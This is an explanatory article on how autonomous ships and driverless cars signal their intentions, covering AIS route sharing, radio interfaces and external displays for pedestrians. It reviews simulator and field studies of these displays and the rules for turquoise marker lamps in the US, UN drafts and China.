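| Lights and sound | Presence, heading, status and a few fixed messages | Anyone close enough to see or hear | Few meanings, and limited range in bad weather |
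| Radio speech | Almost anything, including negotiation | Everyone listening on the channel | Takes time, and words can be misheard |
| AIS | Identity, position, course and speed | Ships and shore stations with a receiver | Updates every few seconds, but many small boats don't have it |
| Route exchange | The next part of the planned route | Ships with a suitable chart display | Goes out of date when the plan changes, and can clutter the chart |

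Under the COLREGs, ships already use lights and sounds to signal their presence, heading and status, as Marine Link explains, and crews must keep watch by sight and hearing. One short blast of the horn means a ship is turning to starboard, and two mean it is turning to port. An autonomous ship could give these signals without any new equipment on other vessels. But sound takes more than five seconds to travel a mile, and an officer inside a closed bridge may not hear it.

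Porathe suggests a purple light on the mast, visible from all sides, to show that a ship is steering itself. He chose purple because ships don't use it for anything else, and carmakers have debated a similar lamp. The light would not show where the ship is going.

Designers have also proposed lights and animated signs that show a vessel's intentions, including signs for a driverless city ferry. These make more sense in a harbour than at sea, because letters would have to be about 2.7 metres tall for someone with normal eyesight to read them from a mile away.

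Officers usually settle a doubtful encounter by radio, as most of the officers in Jose and colleagues' study wanted to do. Prototype autonomous ships can't take part in such calls. In earlier work on communication with nearby vessels, Hodne and Skåden, with Ole Andreas Alsos and Porathe (2022), found that movement was the most important influence on whether other crews trust an autonomous ship. They also described ships that can't understand or answer the radio as a liability. A remote operator could answer for the ship, but someone supervising six ships might first have to find out what the call was about.

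Hodne and Skåden's prototype adds a conversational interface to the electronic chart. An officer selects the autonomous ship and asks about its status, decisions or plans. GPT-3, a language model now several generations old, generates replies from a written description of the ship's surroundings. The replies follow maritime guidelines for radio messages. The prototype also has a switch for urgent calls.

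They tested it with nine ship officers and operators of vessel traffic services (VTS), the shore stations that monitor and advise ships. One scenario was based on the collision between the *Scot Carrier* and the *Karin Høj*. Participants felt that the answers made them aware of the ship's situation, but a fluent answer could still mislead them if the language model misdescribed what the navigation software was going to do. A newer model would probably converse better, but developers would still need to ensure that its answers matched the ship's plan.

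Hodne and Skåden also ask whether officers should be able to negotiate through the interface. To reply "I will pass behind you", the software only has to report its plan. If the officer asks the autonomous ship to pass ahead instead, the software has to decide whether to agree to a manoeuvre that it should avoid under the COLREGs.

### Sharing the route

Large ships must carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which broadcasts their identity, position and movement by radio. Porathe would add an "A" to a ship's symbol on other ships' charts and radar when it is in autonomous mode. The letter would be visible from further away than a purple light, and in daylight. AIS positions usually come from satellite navigation, so a false satellite signal could put a ship in the wrong place on the chart. Officers can check the position by radar, since large ships show up well on it.

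AIS shows where a ship is heading now but not where it will turn. That information already exists, because every ship must plan its route from berth to berth before leaving port. ACCSEAS's *Tactical Exchange of Intended Routes*, from a European project on North Sea navigation, describes the plan as "locked" in the ship's navigation system. With route exchange, the ship would send the next several points on its route to all ships in radio range, and their electronic charts would show them as a line. In 1972, this could have shown the *Adarte*'s pilot that the ferry was going south-west.

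Sharing a route can also show how an autonomous ship will apply the COLREGs, which call for "early" and "substantial" action without giving numbers. If the ship broadcasts a route with a 45-degree turn starting in three minutes, the officer on a nearby ship no longer has to guess when it will turn or by how much.

Porathe's 2019 proposal would send routes over AIS, but AIS has little capacity for extra data. The newer VHF Data Exchange System (VDES) can carry much more. Zhang and colleagues recommend using it for standardised data sharing and call for a standard way to communicate routes and intentions. Without a standard, one company's ship might send a route that another company's chart couldn't display.

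A line on a chart doesn't show when the ship will reach each point, so two routes may cross even though the ships will pass the crossing point half an hour apart. Porathe borrows the "moving haven" from submarines, which use it to avoid each other when they can't see or hear. The chart would show a box moving along each ship's route, marking where the ship should be at that moment, and an officer could run the boxes forward to look for conflicts. But the system works only for ships that take part, and Porathe notes that fishing boats and leisure craft would not.

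### Showing whom the ship has detected

Someone in a small boat may care more about whether a ship has detected them than about its route. Porathe proposes a live online chart, open to anyone, that shows an autonomous ship's position as calculated by its software, the objects it has detected and where it plans to go. In his example, the imaginary *Automat Express* has identified one ship by its AIS signal and has an unidentified echo behind it to port.

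The most useful information may be which boats the ship has failed to detect. A fisherman who sees that his boat isn't on the chart knows that he must keep clear. If his boat is there but the software has misclassified it, he knows to be careful. The perception layer of van de Merwe and colleagues' display shows the same information, but here it goes to the person whom a mistake would endanger.

People need only a phone with a signal to view a public chart, so it could reach those without AIS. But they would have to look at a screen when they should be watching the water, and know in advance which ship to look up. Boaters who see that a ship has detected them could also become overconfident, since the ship will not necessarily have room to avoid them.

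These limits matter because the first autonomous ships are likely to sail where small boats are common. Porathe describes the planned test area for the Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland* as a narrow, busy stretch of coast used by gas carriers and, in summer, many leisure boats and kayaks. Operators at the local traffic centre asked ships to change their planned routes 623 times in 2015. They could also ask for changes to the route an autonomous ship shares, but a kayaker would probably not receive that route.

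### What changed when ships shared their routes

Many tests of route sharing mainly report whether people liked it. Porathe's *Transmitting intended and suggested routes in ship operations* reports that an early prototype was tried outside the simulator, in a search-and-rescue drill, and that all the participants received it very well. In 2014 the ACCSEAS project tested shared routes in a simulator with 11 professionals, including bridge officers, pilots and VTS operators, who were generally positive. *Supporting Situation Awareness on the bridge* (2015) describes their task as approaching port with other ships' planned routes shown on the chart. These reactions are encouraging, but they don't show that ships passed each other more safely.

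In *Are You Planning to Follow Your Route?*, Aylward, Weber and colleagues (2020) measured what participants did in six traffic scenarios based on real places, such as the Dover Strait, with and without other ships' routes on the chart. The distances below are averages in nautical miles.

| Scenarios | Shared routes | Distance when taking action | Closest approach | Breaches of the COLREGs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
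| Meeting and overtaking | No | 2.4 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Meeting and overtaking | Yes | 2.6 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Crossing | No | 4.4 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Crossing | Yes | 5.2 | 1.3 | 8 |

With shared routes, participants left more room and acted earlier. In crossings they acted 0.8 miles sooner, or about three minutes at a closing speed of 15 knots. But they also broke the COLREGs 11 times, compared with twice without the routes. These counts are small, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

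In one of the scenarios, set in the Dover Strait, the chart could show that no ships would come close if they all kept to their routes and speeds. A participant might then reasonably see no need to give way, even though the rules required it because they are based on the present risk of collision. This works if the other ship turns where its shared route shows it will. If it doesn't, or if a third vessel without the display expects everyone to follow the rules, the decision not to give way creates a new danger. When only some ships have the equipment, route sharing could therefore make those ships more predictable to each other but less predictable to the rest.

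The participants' opinions were more favourable than this result. In 68 of 71 answers after the scenarios, they said shared routes had improved their situation awareness. Of the 24 who answered a final questionnaire, 17 said they could trust the routes most of the time or always. But 14 saw a high or extremely high risk that navigators would rely too much on the routes, and 17 thought it likely that navigators would start judging the risk of collision from the chart instead of from radar and their own eyes.

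A Dutch simulator study came closer to the case of an autonomous ship because software did the steering. The research institute MARIN carried it out for Rijkswaterstaat (2022), the national waterways agency. The study used trackpilots, which steer an inland vessel along a set track while the skipper controls the speed. Six experienced skippers, in two groups of three, sailed eight scenarios on simulated Dutch waterways. In five scenarios, one group could see the planned tracks of surrounding vessels and the other could not.

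The researchers observed that skippers with shared tracks anticipated other vessels' movements earlier and used the radio less. In one scenario, skippers noticed changes to each other's tracks and resolved a potentially unsafe encounter less than a minute before meeting, without speaking. The researchers also saw several new problems:

- Some skippers waited for others to respond to their track. If both did this, neither would move.
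- Skippers sometimes changed their track just before an encounter, when others were already relying on the old one.
- The trackpilots didn't always follow the track they were broadcasting, and skippers were slow to notice.
- In heavy traffic, overlapping lines made it hard to tell which track belonged to which vessel.

The researchers also suspected that skippers might break priority rules more often because shared tracks made them feel safer. This fits Aylward and colleagues' count of breaches, but the suspicion is only an impression based on six skippers.

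The skippers rated the safety benefit of shared tracks at 5.6 out of 7 on average. They found the tracks most useful in fog (7) and least useful in busy traffic (4), probably because fog hides the movements they would normally watch, while heavy traffic fills the chart with lines.

The waiting that MARIN observed is a mild form of the exploitation problem. A skipper who has broadcast a track may feel entitled to keep to it and expect everyone else to adapt. If an autonomous ship always adapted, the skipper would be right to expect this and would have no reason to behave differently.

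In another simulation, described in *Communicating intended routes in ECDIS*, bridge crews began dragging points on their own shared routes to settle crossings in advance, much as they might have agreed on a manoeuvre by radio. The researchers, Porathe, Lützhöft and Praetorius, had not planned for this and wanted further study of how it fits with the COLREGs. If an autonomous ship's software recalculated its route whenever another crew moved a point, the two ships could keep adjusting to each other without agreeing on how to cross. The software would need a rule for when to stop changing its plan, and other crews would need to know that rule.

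*Automation transparency in the maritime domain* (2022), a Norwegian master's thesis, notes that leisure boats lack the equipment for route sharing. It tested external displays for boat drivers and ferry passengers in virtual reality, and concluded that a display should show both the vessel's status and its intention. The thesis describes its results as promising but in need of confirmation by physical experiments. Tests on the water would be especially important for boat drivers, who may have to read a display through spray or against low sun while steering.

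## Messages on driverless cars for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers

A pedestrian has less than five seconds to work out what a car will do if it is 40 metres away and approaching at 30 kilometres per hour, whereas an officer on another ship usually has several minutes to work out what an autonomous vessel will do. Pedestrians can look for a nod, a wave or a glance from a human driver. Researchers and carmakers have proposed external displays to replace these signals on driverless cars.

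### How much people use a driver's face

Whether driverless cars need messages to replace drivers' faces and gestures depends on how much people rely on those cues now. People seem to go mostly by the vehicle's movement. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) cites research in which pedestrians decided whether to cross mainly from a vehicle's speed, distance and motion. It also cites an argument by Moore and colleagues that removing the driver leaves no social gap to fill. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reports that early trials with hidden drivers found people read a seemingly driverless car's movements in largely the same way as those of a car with a visible driver.

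Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) note in *On face value* that some researchers consider eye contact important to how pedestrians and drivers deal with each other, while others have seen little of it at the roadside.

A person in the driver's seat can also give the wrong impression. *To Walk or Not to Walk* (2017) describes an early study in which Lagström and Lundgren showed people photographs of someone in that seat. The person held the wheel and looked into the camera in one photograph, and appeared to be asleep in another. The researchers worried that pedestrians would take a sleeping or reading "driver" as a sign that the car wasn't about to move.

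A car's movement is least informative when the car has just begun to slow down. Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) point out in *eHMI for All* that the car may be giving way, approaching cautiously or still uncertain. A car that brakes gently from 30 kilometres per hour to a stop over 40 metres slows by only about 3 kilometres per hour in the first second, which is hard to notice from the front. A display could show immediately that the car is stopping.

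### The main designs

Tran and her colleagues reviewed 620 publications from 2014 to 2025. The table shows how many studies tested each of the five most common designs for the car itself.

| Design | Studies | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lights | 163 | A strip or band that pulses or changes colour | People have to learn what the signal means |
| Screens | 153 | Words or symbols on the bumper, windscreen or roof | Not everyone knows the language or symbol |
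| Humanlike features | 47 | Eyes that follow a pedestrian, a smile | Unclear whom the car is addressing when several people are present |
| Sound | 44 | Tones or speech | Hard to hear in noise, and confusing if many cars use it |
| Projection | 37 | A zebra crossing or path on the road surface | Depends on light and weather |

Carmakers' concept vehicles have used all of these. An Audi used a laser to spell "Stop!" for pedestrians, a car from the Swedish firm Semcon displayed a smile, and Volvo suggested beaming sound at particular people.

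Words are much more practical on a street than at sea. Someone with normal eyesight can just read letters about 6 centimetres tall from 40 metres away, but would need larger ones to read them quickly. Light signals work in any language, but designers have few colours to choose from because red, amber and green already have meanings in traffic. A green light on a car could mean either that the pedestrian may go or that the car is going. Many researchers therefore use cyan, which has no established meaning.

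### "Stopping" or "walk"

Designers also have to decide whether a display should show what the car is doing or what the person should do. Researchers call a message such as "braking" allocentric, because it describes the car, and one such as "walk" egocentric, because it takes the pedestrian's point of view.

In the SAT model, "braking" is level 1 information about the car's state and plan. "Walk" gives a conclusion about what is safe for the pedestrian without showing what the car will do, so it isn't transparency in this sense. To reach that conclusion reliably, the software would need information about every other vehicle that might hit her.

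A car's message can also reach people it isn't meant for. If a car shows "walk" to an adult at the kerb, a child further along the pavement can see it too, whereas a statement that the car is stopping remains true whoever reads it. This is one reason why the reviews that Tran and colleagues examined mostly recommend statements rather than instructions, even though participants in some studies prefer instructions. The UK's Highway Code similarly tells human drivers not to wave, flash their lights or sound their horn to invite pedestrians across, as Large and colleagues note.

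### One signal for pedestrians, drivers and cyclists

Most experiments have tested displays only with pedestrians. In Colley and colleagues' virtual-reality study, 40 people aged 21 to 30 each took the roles of pedestrian, driver and cyclist in turn, walking across a room, sitting at a steering wheel and pedalling a stationary bicycle. The automated cars had either no display or a cyan light band on all four sides, which pulsed slowly to show that the car was giving way.

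- **Pedestrians** crossed a two-lane road. Half the cars in the near lane were automated and the rest had drivers. After 18 seconds, the next automated car stopped for the participant.
- **Drivers** turned left at a junction where, under German rules, each of three vehicles had to wait for another.
- **Cyclists** rode straight on while automated cars waited to turn right across their path.

Participants completed each task with and without the display at three levels of distraction: nobody else nearby, bystanders at the roadside, or another road user crossing the participant's path. Each participant completed 18 trials.

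| Measure | Without display | With display |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety (−3 to +3) | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Mental demand (1 to 20) | 10.2 | 7.8 |
| Pedestrians' time before entering the road | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |
| Drivers' time before entering the junction | 15.1 s | 13.8 s |
| Cyclists' time before entering the junction | 18.8 s | 20.2 s |

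Drivers, cyclists and pedestrians all felt safer with the display, and distraction did not reliably change how much safer they felt. Drivers moved off 1.3 seconds sooner with it, but cyclists entered the junction 1.4 seconds later and pedestrians set off at about the same time.

Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve all three groups. The ratings support this, but the times support it less clearly. Cyclists may have slowed down to read the light, since they also looked at the automated cars more in two of the three distraction conditions. This could be sensible caution, but a signal meant to resolve a situation quickly should not usually slow people down. The bicycle simulator also braked sluggishly, which may have affected how people rode.

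The timing of the scenario may explain the pedestrians' result. When no other road user crossed their path, they entered the road after 13 or 14 seconds on average, but the car that would stop for them was due after 18 seconds at the earliest. If the researchers measured both times from the same point, many participants must have crossed through an earlier gap, before the display could help them.

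Participants also knew what the light meant. The paper describes its meaning as unexplained, but the instructions in the appendix told them that the light would blink as soon as the car intended to let them cross. The cars that showed this signal always gave way, so trusting the system was always the right choice, as in the Antwerp survey of seafarers. The higher ratings therefore can't show whether people would have noticed a mistake.

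### Separating the light from the braking

In normal driving, a display that signals a car is stopping comes on while the car is braking, so it is hard to tell whether people respond to the display or the braking. Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles*, varied the two independently. They used a real self-driving car at a crosswalk on a Spanish university campus, with a backup driver hidden behind the sun visor.

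The 32 participants, aged about 40 on average, started with their backs to the road. When a researcher gave the signal, they turned round, walked to the crosswalk and decided when to cross. The car approached at 30 kilometres per hour and began braking either gently, 40 metres before the crosswalk, or hard, 20 metres before it. In two of the four test runs, a strip on the car's bumper was red while the car cruised and turned green when the car started to slow down. To make the risk seem real, the researchers began with a run in which the car didn't stop, and didn't tell participants that it would stop in all the others.

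After each run, participants rated how confident they had been that the car would stop for them. The averages below come from the published counts of their answers.

| Braking | Light strip | Confidence (1 to 7) | When people stepped into the lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Off | 5.3 | Earlier than with hard braking |
| Gentle | On | 6.2 | Earliest |
| Hard | Off | 4.7 | Late |
| Hard | On | 5.3 | No earlier than with the light off |

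"Earlier" here means the car was further away. When the car braked hard, the light raised people's confidence to about the level they had reported for gentle braking without a light, but they stepped out no sooner. They may even have taken slightly more risk with the light on, since they left a smaller margin by one measure, the time the car would have needed to reach them at its current speed.

Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that the danger people perceive in a car's movement outweighs what its display shows. This is plausible, but participants may also have had too little time to use the light when the car braked hard. The light turned green only when braking began. At that point the car was 20 metres away (2.4 seconds at its current speed) under hard braking, and 40 metres away (4.8 seconds) under gentle braking. Testing a light that turned green at 40 metres in both cases would separate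 these explanations.

Early, gentle braking, which needs no new equipment, made people more confident and quicker to cross. The light display helped most when the car already braked this way. Even the "hard" braking was fairly mild, at less than a fifth of the acceleration due to gravity, so the study doesn't show how people would respond to the display during an emergency stop.

### When only some cars have displays

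A pedestrian often has to watch several cars at once, and for many years only some of them will have displays. In *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) examined how a message on one car affects people's response to another. In virtual reality, 45 people aged 20 to 28 crossed two lanes of driverless cars. In every trial, the cars in one lane gave way and those in the other did not.

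The cars in each lane displayed either no message, a statement ("Braking" or "Driving"), or an instruction ("Walk" or "Stop"). The researchers tested all nine combinations. Each message was accurate for the car that displayed it.

The most dangerous arrangement was when cars in the far lane gave way and cars in the near lane did not. A pedestrian who responded to "Walk" on a far car would step in front of a near one. The researchers counted participants as misled if they spent unusually little time looking at the near cars and also unusually little time waiting to cross, compared with trials in which the far cars had no display.

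| Near car, not stopping | Far car, giving way | People misled |
|---|---|---|
| No display | "Walk" | 53% |
| "Stop" | "Walk" | 47% |
| "Driving" | "Walk" | 9% |
| No display | "Braking" | 11% |
| "Stop" | "Braking" | 11% |
| "Driving" | "Braking" | 7% |

When the near cars had no display, "Walk" misled 24 of the 45 participants and "Braking" misled five. This is good evidence for the objection that people may apply a message to the wrong situation. "Walk" is meant for the pedestrian, but it is safe to follow only in the lane in front of the car displaying it.

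"Stop" on the near car hardly helped, but "Driving" did. Perhaps this is because a pedestrian who sees both "Stop" and "Walk" has contradictory instructions and may follow the one she prefers, while "Driving" describes what the car that could hit her is doing. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation, and participants could have noticed one word more easily than the other.

Statements such as "Braking" did not always mislead fewer people than instructions such as "Walk". When the near lane gave way and the far lane did not, "Walk" on the near car misled 42 percent of participants if the far cars had no displays, compared with 16 percent for "Braking". If the far cars had displays too, "Walk" misled 4 percent and "Braking" about 30 percent. Even when every car gave an instruction, "Walk" on the far car misled 47 percent if the near car showed "Stop". Whichever lane gave way,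 "Walk" misled the most people when the cars in the other lane had no display, which will be common while only some cars have them.

Displays also changed how long people waited. Participants waited 11.7 seconds on average when no car had a display, and between 7.6 and 9.5 seconds when cars in one lane had them. When cars in both lanes had displays, participants waited between 13.4 and 15 seconds, presumably because they had more to read and reconcile. A study with one car and one pedestrian would have found the shorter waits but missed this increase.

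A shorter wait wasn't necessarily safer. Ye and colleagues measured the time between a pedestrian leaving the point where the two paths crossed and the car reaching it. They classed anything under 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict. In the near lane, this margin averaged 2.6 seconds without displays and between 1.2 and 2 seconds with them. These averages combine cars that were giving way with cars that were not, and a small margin is much less worrying when the car is about to stop.

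Participants nevertheless rated instructions as more useful and satisfying than statements. Forecast users in Short's experiment also preferred a display that did not improve their decisions, so a company that chooses its design by asking people what they like could pick one that does not help them.

### When the display is wrong

Far fewer studies have looked at the separate problem of displays that give wrong information about their own car. Only 14 of the studies in Tran and colleagues' review examined malfunctions, misleading signals and overtrust. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which messages telling people what to do prompted them to cross too soon, even when it was unsafe.

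Their own experiment gives indirect evidence that trust can be harmful. Participants who trusted driverless cars or their displays more had more serious conflicts in the near lane, while those who understood the displays better had fewer. Trust may not have caused the conflicts, since people who take more risks may also be more trusting.

A display can create this danger only if people act on it before the car's movement confirms it. *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems* (2025) compared 153 responses to the same crossing scenario with and without a display. With the display, the number of people who chose to cross immediately rose from one (0.65 percent) to 13 (8.5 percent), and the share who waited for the car to stop fell from 41 to 30 percent. Most people remained cautious, but more would have depended on the display being right.

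Even a small increase in the number of people who step out immediately could matter across a large fleet. Suppose 4,000 cars each signal that they are giving way 50 times a day, and one signal in 10,000 is wrong, which makes 20 wrong signals a day. If the display leads an extra 8 percent of people to step out immediately, one or two more people a day will walk in front of a car that isn't giving way. Many of these cars would still brake in time, and the error rate is invented, but the example shows why a test on a few dozen people can't establish that a display is safe.

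One safeguard is to connect the display to the brakes, so that it shows "stopping" only when the car is slowing down. This makes the signal later and less useful. Some of Colley and colleagues' participants complained that the light came too late to help, and the researchers recommend showing it when the car is still three to five seconds away. An earlier signal gives people more time to respond, but it also leaves more time for the software to change its plan after the signal appears.

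A message can also become wrong a few seconds after the car displays it. When the Waymo in Austin stopped for the school bus, a display showing "waiting" would have been accurate until the remote assistant answered "No". A child relying on it would then have needed a clear warning that the car was about to move. The experiments by Colley, Izquierdo and their colleagues tested cars that stopped and stayed stopped, so they don't show how well people notice such a change.

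### What people do when nobody has briefed them

Laboratory participants know that the display matters because they are taking part in a study about it. Ye and colleagues told their participants to pay attention to any information on the vehicles. People on an ordinary street have other things to look at, and real traffic can injure them.

Some researchers avoid the first problem by hiding the driver. According to *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), the most common method is a costume that makes the driver look like an empty car seat. Passers-by then encounter a car that appears driverless, without knowing that it is part of an experiment.

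Large and colleagues drove such a car, a Nissan Leaf, around the University of Nottingham's campus for five days. A colleague in the back seat operated the display, and researchers at four crossing points asked people to complete a short survey, according to the University of Nottingham (2023). The team recorded more than ten hours of video of 520 pedestrians and collected 64 responses to the survey.

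Researchers compared no display with three display designs that conveyed the car's behaviour, awareness and intention. One showed a human face, another a picture of a car, and the third an abstract version of human features. People rated the face and the car picture best for clarity, confidence and trust, and liked the face most. The abstract design was the least clear and least trusted.

Many pedestrians said they still used the car's movement to decide when to cross, even though they wanted future driverless cars to communicate explicitly. Izquierdo and colleagues found the same gap between feelings and decisions, but these pedestrians hadn't signed up for an experiment.

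The face also attracted more and longer glances. In *I, AV*, an earlier report on the same fieldwork, Large, Hallewell and colleagues (2023) found that the most explicitly humanlike display lengthened crossing times. People may have slowed down out of curiosity, which might fade as such cars became familiar. If it didn't, the display would be hard to justify on safety grounds, because it would keep people in the road for longer. Some pedestrians also gestured at the car, apparently to thank it or to show that they wanted to cross.

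In hidden-driver studies, a person steers and brakes, so the car may move more like an ordinary car than a driverless one would. Researchers also can't send a car with a misleading display toward unsuspecting pedestrians, so the most realistic method is unsuitable for testing the most serious objection.

Results depend on the study method. In a review by Rouchitsas and Alm, cited by Tran and colleagues, virtual-reality experiments tended to show clear benefits, while physical prototypes and simulated driverless cars gave more varied and sometimes inconclusive results. Only ten studies in Tran and colleagues' own review took place where driverless cars were already operating or on public roads. The evidence that displays improve real crossings is therefore much weaker than one would expect from the number of publications.

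### From hundreds of studies to a few signals

Most of the designs that researchers have tested never reach the road. Tran and colleagues compare the progression to a funnel.

| Stage | What they found |
|---|---|
| Research | 620 publications on lights, words, faces, sound, projections, wearable devices and moving parts |
| Company plans | 7 patents and 29 concepts for passenger cars, nearly as varied as the research |
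| Vehicles on the road | 10 passenger-car deployments, mostly with lights, simple symbols and basic sounds |
| Rules and standards | Mainly limits on colour and lighting, and lamps that show only that automation is on |

They see this narrowing as convergence on simple signals robust enough for everyday use. The narrowing is weaker evidence that those signals work best. Existing lighting rules were written for cars with drivers and restrict the colours and flashing patterns that any vehicle may use. One United Nations regulation, for example, allows only white symbols in projections onto the road. A company may choose a plain light because it is cheap and legal, even if another design would help pedestrians more.

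Researchers still disagree about whether cars need these displays. Tran and colleagues draw on a review by de Winter and Dodou that covers both sides. Critics argue that people can already tell what they need to know from a car's movement, that displays compete for limited attention, and that people may rely on displays too much. Supporters reply that road users want displays, that displays can correct misreadings of a car's movement, and that they can convey information that movement cannot.

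*Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* mentions earlier research in which displays shortened crossings by about a second, and suggests that this may not justify their cost. The objection is reasonable if saving time is the main purpose. Preventing even a few collisions would be worth far more, but none of these experiments shows that the displays do this.

Tran and colleagues think the question should be when a display is useful, for whom and in what form, not whether displays are necessary in general. They compare the debate with the history of indicators and brake lights, which began as optional additions to hand signals. The comparison is limited because an indicator has the same basic meaning on every car, while a pedestrian today might have to learn a different code for each company's robotaxis. Tran and colleagues therefore recommend a small set of standard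 signals that companies could extend for particular places or users.

The experiments support this narrower view. When a car has room to brake early, people can already infer much of what it intends from its movement. A display can add more when the movement is ambiguous, as at the junction in Colley and colleagues' study where every vehicle had to wait for another. It can do the most harm when a pedestrian is watching several cars and only some of them have messages.

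### What robotaxis display

Robotaxi companies have taken different approaches. The following picture comes from Tran and colleagues' survey of public sources, which runs to 2025.

| Company | External signals |
|---|---|
| Waymo | Symbols on a rooftop dome, audio alerts and reversing beeps |
| Zoox | Coloured lights and ordinary indicators |
| Baidu Apollo and Pony.ai | No widely used special display on public record, so people rely mainly on movement |
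| WeRide | An ordinary horn, used in line with local custom |

Waymo has added signals to its cars in stages. In 2020 the dome showed only an identifier to help passengers find their car. By 2023 it also showed yellow and green symbols to warn others of people crossing or of passengers getting in or out, and it could warn cyclists that a door was about to open. The cars could also play audio alerts for emergency responders. A separate melody helps passengers with low vision find the right car. Waymo added the legally required reversing beeps in 2025.

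The door warning is a good use of a display because the car has already stopped, so its movement can't show a cyclist approaching from behind that a passenger is about to get out. The warning also gives information and leaves the cyclist to decide whether to brake or move over. But Tran and colleagues describe these signals without assessing how well they work, and the companies' decision to use them doesn't by itself show that cyclists notice the warning in time.

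A stationary car could also show why it has stopped and whether it is about to move. The fire crews stuck behind Waymos during the San Francisco blackout had no way of knowing either thing. With a message such as "waiting for remote assistance", a crew could have known that the car was unlikely to move soon and looked for another route, though the road would still have been blocked. Researchers have barely studied this use. Of the 620 publications, 424 dealt with pedestrians and only three with specialised groups such as construction workers and first responders.

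## Lamps that mark a car as driving itself

The simplest external display is a lamp that is lit only while software is driving the car. It doesn't show whether the car is about to stop. Robotaxis hardly need one, because an empty driver's seat and large roof sensors already show that they drive themselves. A lamp would be more informative on a private car, where the person behind the wheel may not be driving.

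The car's level of automation determines whether that person has to watch the road. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes, but the driver must supervise it constantly. At Level 3, the car drives itself in limited conditions, and the person can look away but must take over when alerted. At Level 4 and above, the car doesn't depend on anyone taking over. Level 2 and Level 3 cars can look identical from outside, so a police officer who sees someone watching a film at the wheel can't tell whether the car is driving itself.

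### Why turquoise

The idea of using a lamp to mark a car as driving itself goes back at least to 2011, when Nevada was drafting rules for automated driving. Smith, in *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, recalls that the state's motor vehicle director, Bruce Breslow, called the proposed signal the "Bresbulb". SAE International, an engineering standards body, issued J3134, a recommendation for such lamps, in May 2019. The current version, *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), gives guidelines for their use, performance, installation, activation and switching. Carmakers have to follow it only where a law requires them to.

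SAE recommended turquoise so that the lamp would stand out from a vehicle's other lights, according to the California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 480* (2025), an analysis of a bill to allow the lamps. Mercedes-Benz says that other road users recognise the colour quickly and that it did better than other colours in tests with volunteers. A carmakers' association told the committee that, in studies at the University of Michigan and Ulm University, pedestrians and drivers better understood that a vehicle was under a different kind of control when its lamp was not white, red or yellow. These results support choosing a new colour, but people who understand the lamp may not behave more safely around it.

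### Status without intention

*Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* describes a University of Waterloo research car with separate marker lamps and intention signals. The marker lamp was a 13-centimetre strip of eight LEDs. Longer strips could show what the car was about to do, and the researchers programmed the lights with patterns such as blinking, expanding and shrinking.

A marker lamp provides only part of level 1 of the SAT model, because it shows the car's state but not its goals or plans. A marker lamp would have stayed on both when the Waymo in Austin stopped for the school bus and when it then drove past.

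The lamps' turquoise colour could also cause confusion, because many researchers use cyan, a similar colour, for displays that show a car is giving way. A pedestrian who had learned that meaning might think a marker lamp means the car will stop. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026) summarises a proposal to the United Nations that would make the two easier to tell apart. Marker lamps would shine steadily, changing brightness only to dim at night.

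Brightness is also a compromise, because a lamp has to be visible in sunlight without dazzling people after dark. The limits below are in candela, a measure of how much light a lamp sends in a given direction. The SAE limits come from *Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020), so they predate the latest revision. The others come from *ADS marker lamps* (June 2026), draft UN specifications by GTB, a group of vehicle-lighting experts.

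| Lamp | By day | By night |
|---|---|---|
| SAE J3134 | 2.5–300 | 0.5–125 |
| UN draft, front | 50–300 | 10–125 |
| UN draft, rear | 20–120 | 4–42 |

The Waterloo marker lamp emitted up to 28 candela. That met SAE's limits, but the UN draft would require a brighter lamp on the front of a car during the day.

### Permission in the United States

In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz received the first American permits for turquoise lamps that show a car is driving itself, for cars with its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot. Electrek's *If you see a Mercedes EQS with turquoise lights, it’s driving itself* (2023) reports that the company built the lamps into the front and rear lights and both outside mirrors. California's permit covered test cars on freeways, as part of a two-year Highway Patrol pilot. Nevada's permit, according to Mercedes-Benz, covered production cars from model year 2026 and was to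 last until the law changed.

California then broadened the permission through SB 480, which became law on 6 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB480*, 2025). Since 1 January 2026, the law has allowed any car with an automated driving system to carry lamps that meet J3134 and a related SAE standard, according to PolicyRisk's *California SB 480*. It does not require the lamps.

Federal rules don't require them either. NHTSA's lighting standard, FMVSS 108, bars additional lamps that make the required ones less effective. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Tweaks Rules So Robo-Cars Can Skip Driver-Side Labels* lists a federal proposal to adapt this standard to automated vehicles. GTB refers to the proposal in its November comments on the UN draft when discussing how bright marker lamps should be, so the proposal probably covers them.

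In Germany, Drive Pilot can drive at up to 95 kilometres per hour in the right-hand motorway lane. In its account of the German system, Mercedes-Benz says only that test vehicles will carry the lamps. This is more limited than Nevada's permission, which covers cars on sale.

### China bans one lamp and proposes another

Chinese carmakers put similar lamps on cars that could not drive themselves. Li Auto introduced blue exterior lights in 2022 to show that driver assistance was on, and other companies followed, according to Sixth Tone's *Out of the Blue* (2026). In a Chinese shopping mall, Smith saw turquoise lamps on Level 2 cars from more than one manufacturer. He warned that if such cars used the colour, nobody could rely on it to mean that a car was driving itself.

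The signal would quickly lose its value if cars using supervised driver assistance showed it too. Suppose 10 cars on a road are driving themselves with a turquoise lamp on, and 40 others show the same colour while a person supervises driver assistance. A police officer who concluded from the lamp that a car was driving itself would be right only one time in five.

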